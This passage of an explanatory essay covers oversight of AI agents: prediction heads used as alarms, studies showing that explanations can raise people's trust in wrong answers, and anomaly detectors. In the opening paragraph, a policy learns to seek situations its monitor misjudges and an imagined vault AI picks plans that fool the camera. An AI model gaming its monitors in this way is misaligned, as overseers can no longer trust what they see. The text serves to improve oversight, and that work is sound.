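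Blocking the reward gradient, as Lin and colleagues did, prevents training from changing the head in this way. The policy can still learn to seek out situations that the head misjudges. If the head often misses glass doors, a robot that loses reward for every alarm may learn to take routes with glass doors. The imaginary vault AI has the same fault, because it searches for plans whose footage looks good, including plans that fool the camera. Engineers who use predictions as alarms should therefore retest them after training the policy, on situations that played no part in the reward.

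### Whether people trust explanations too much

A faithful and complete explanation can still lead people to overlook errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used two or eight features, multiplied each by a fixed number and added the results. Some participants saw the fixed numbers, and others saw only the predicted price. Both groups received the same predictions, so only the presentation could cause a difference between them.

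In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's workings were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions on typical apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

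Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In another experiment, they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better when they made their own estimates before learning about it. An overseer's display could flag unusual situations and ask for a judgement before it shows the agent's prediction.

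Written reasoning may also make people more inclined to agree with an AI. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who had information that the AI lacked and were told so. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of decisions when shown no reasoning, 81.3% when shown a short version and 81.7% when shown a long one. When people had no extra information, agreement rose less, from 88.7% to 90.7% with the long version.

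More agreement is a problem only if people accept more wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured whether they do, using difficult science and mathematics questions that participants could follow but were unlikely to solve. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The last two columns of the table are derived from the paper's reported accuracy figures.

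| What people saw with the question | Judgements correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Full reasoning raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, so it seems to have helped people as much overall as the two-sided arguments did. The two-sided arguments look better for catching mistakes, but with about 100 wrong answers in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 7 points. The study therefore can't reliably show which explanation led people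 to accept the fewest wrong answers.

People may also misjudge how well they understand an agent. Towers and colleagues asked participants how confident they were each time they identified a Ms Pacman agent's goal. With the chart of expected rewards, confident participants were right 36.9% of the time and unconfident ones 30.6%, a small difference. With a description of the agent's next action, very confident answers were right 20.8% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. A developer therefore learns little about whether a display helps overseers by asking for their opinion of it.

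### The case for partial explanations

An overseer can rarely get a complete explanation, and the alternative to a partial one is often no explanation at all. For the deep networks that played Pong, an overseer would have had only high scores and importance maps that looked reasonable. The researchers got the idea of hiding the opponent from a readable agent, and the test then worked on agents that were not readable.

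Mallen and colleagues argue that a method of reading a model's internal information can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose an operator and the robot's prediction head each miss 40% of dangerous forks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fork only 16% of the time. If the head is a human simulator, meaning it has learned to copy human judgement, mistakes included, both still miss 40%. It therefore fails in the cases where an overseer most needs help. A head that shares an encoder with the policy has a related weakness, because the head and the policy are both likely to miss a crate that the encoder fails to detect.

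An overseer can get warnings that don't depend on copying human answers by looking for unusual internal activity. Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to the models' internal features using only Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. The detector can't identify the right answer, but an overseer can use it to decide when to check the output in some other way.

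The strongest evidence against partial explanations comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people did worse on an unusual case when given an explanation, even though it was complete. An incomplete explanation could do more harm if it gave people a reason to stop checking. On balance, a tested but incomplete prediction seems worth having for finding faults and raising alarms, where it mainly prompts further checks. In an audit, it can be worse than no prediction if the auditor accepts it instead of testing for other influences on the action.
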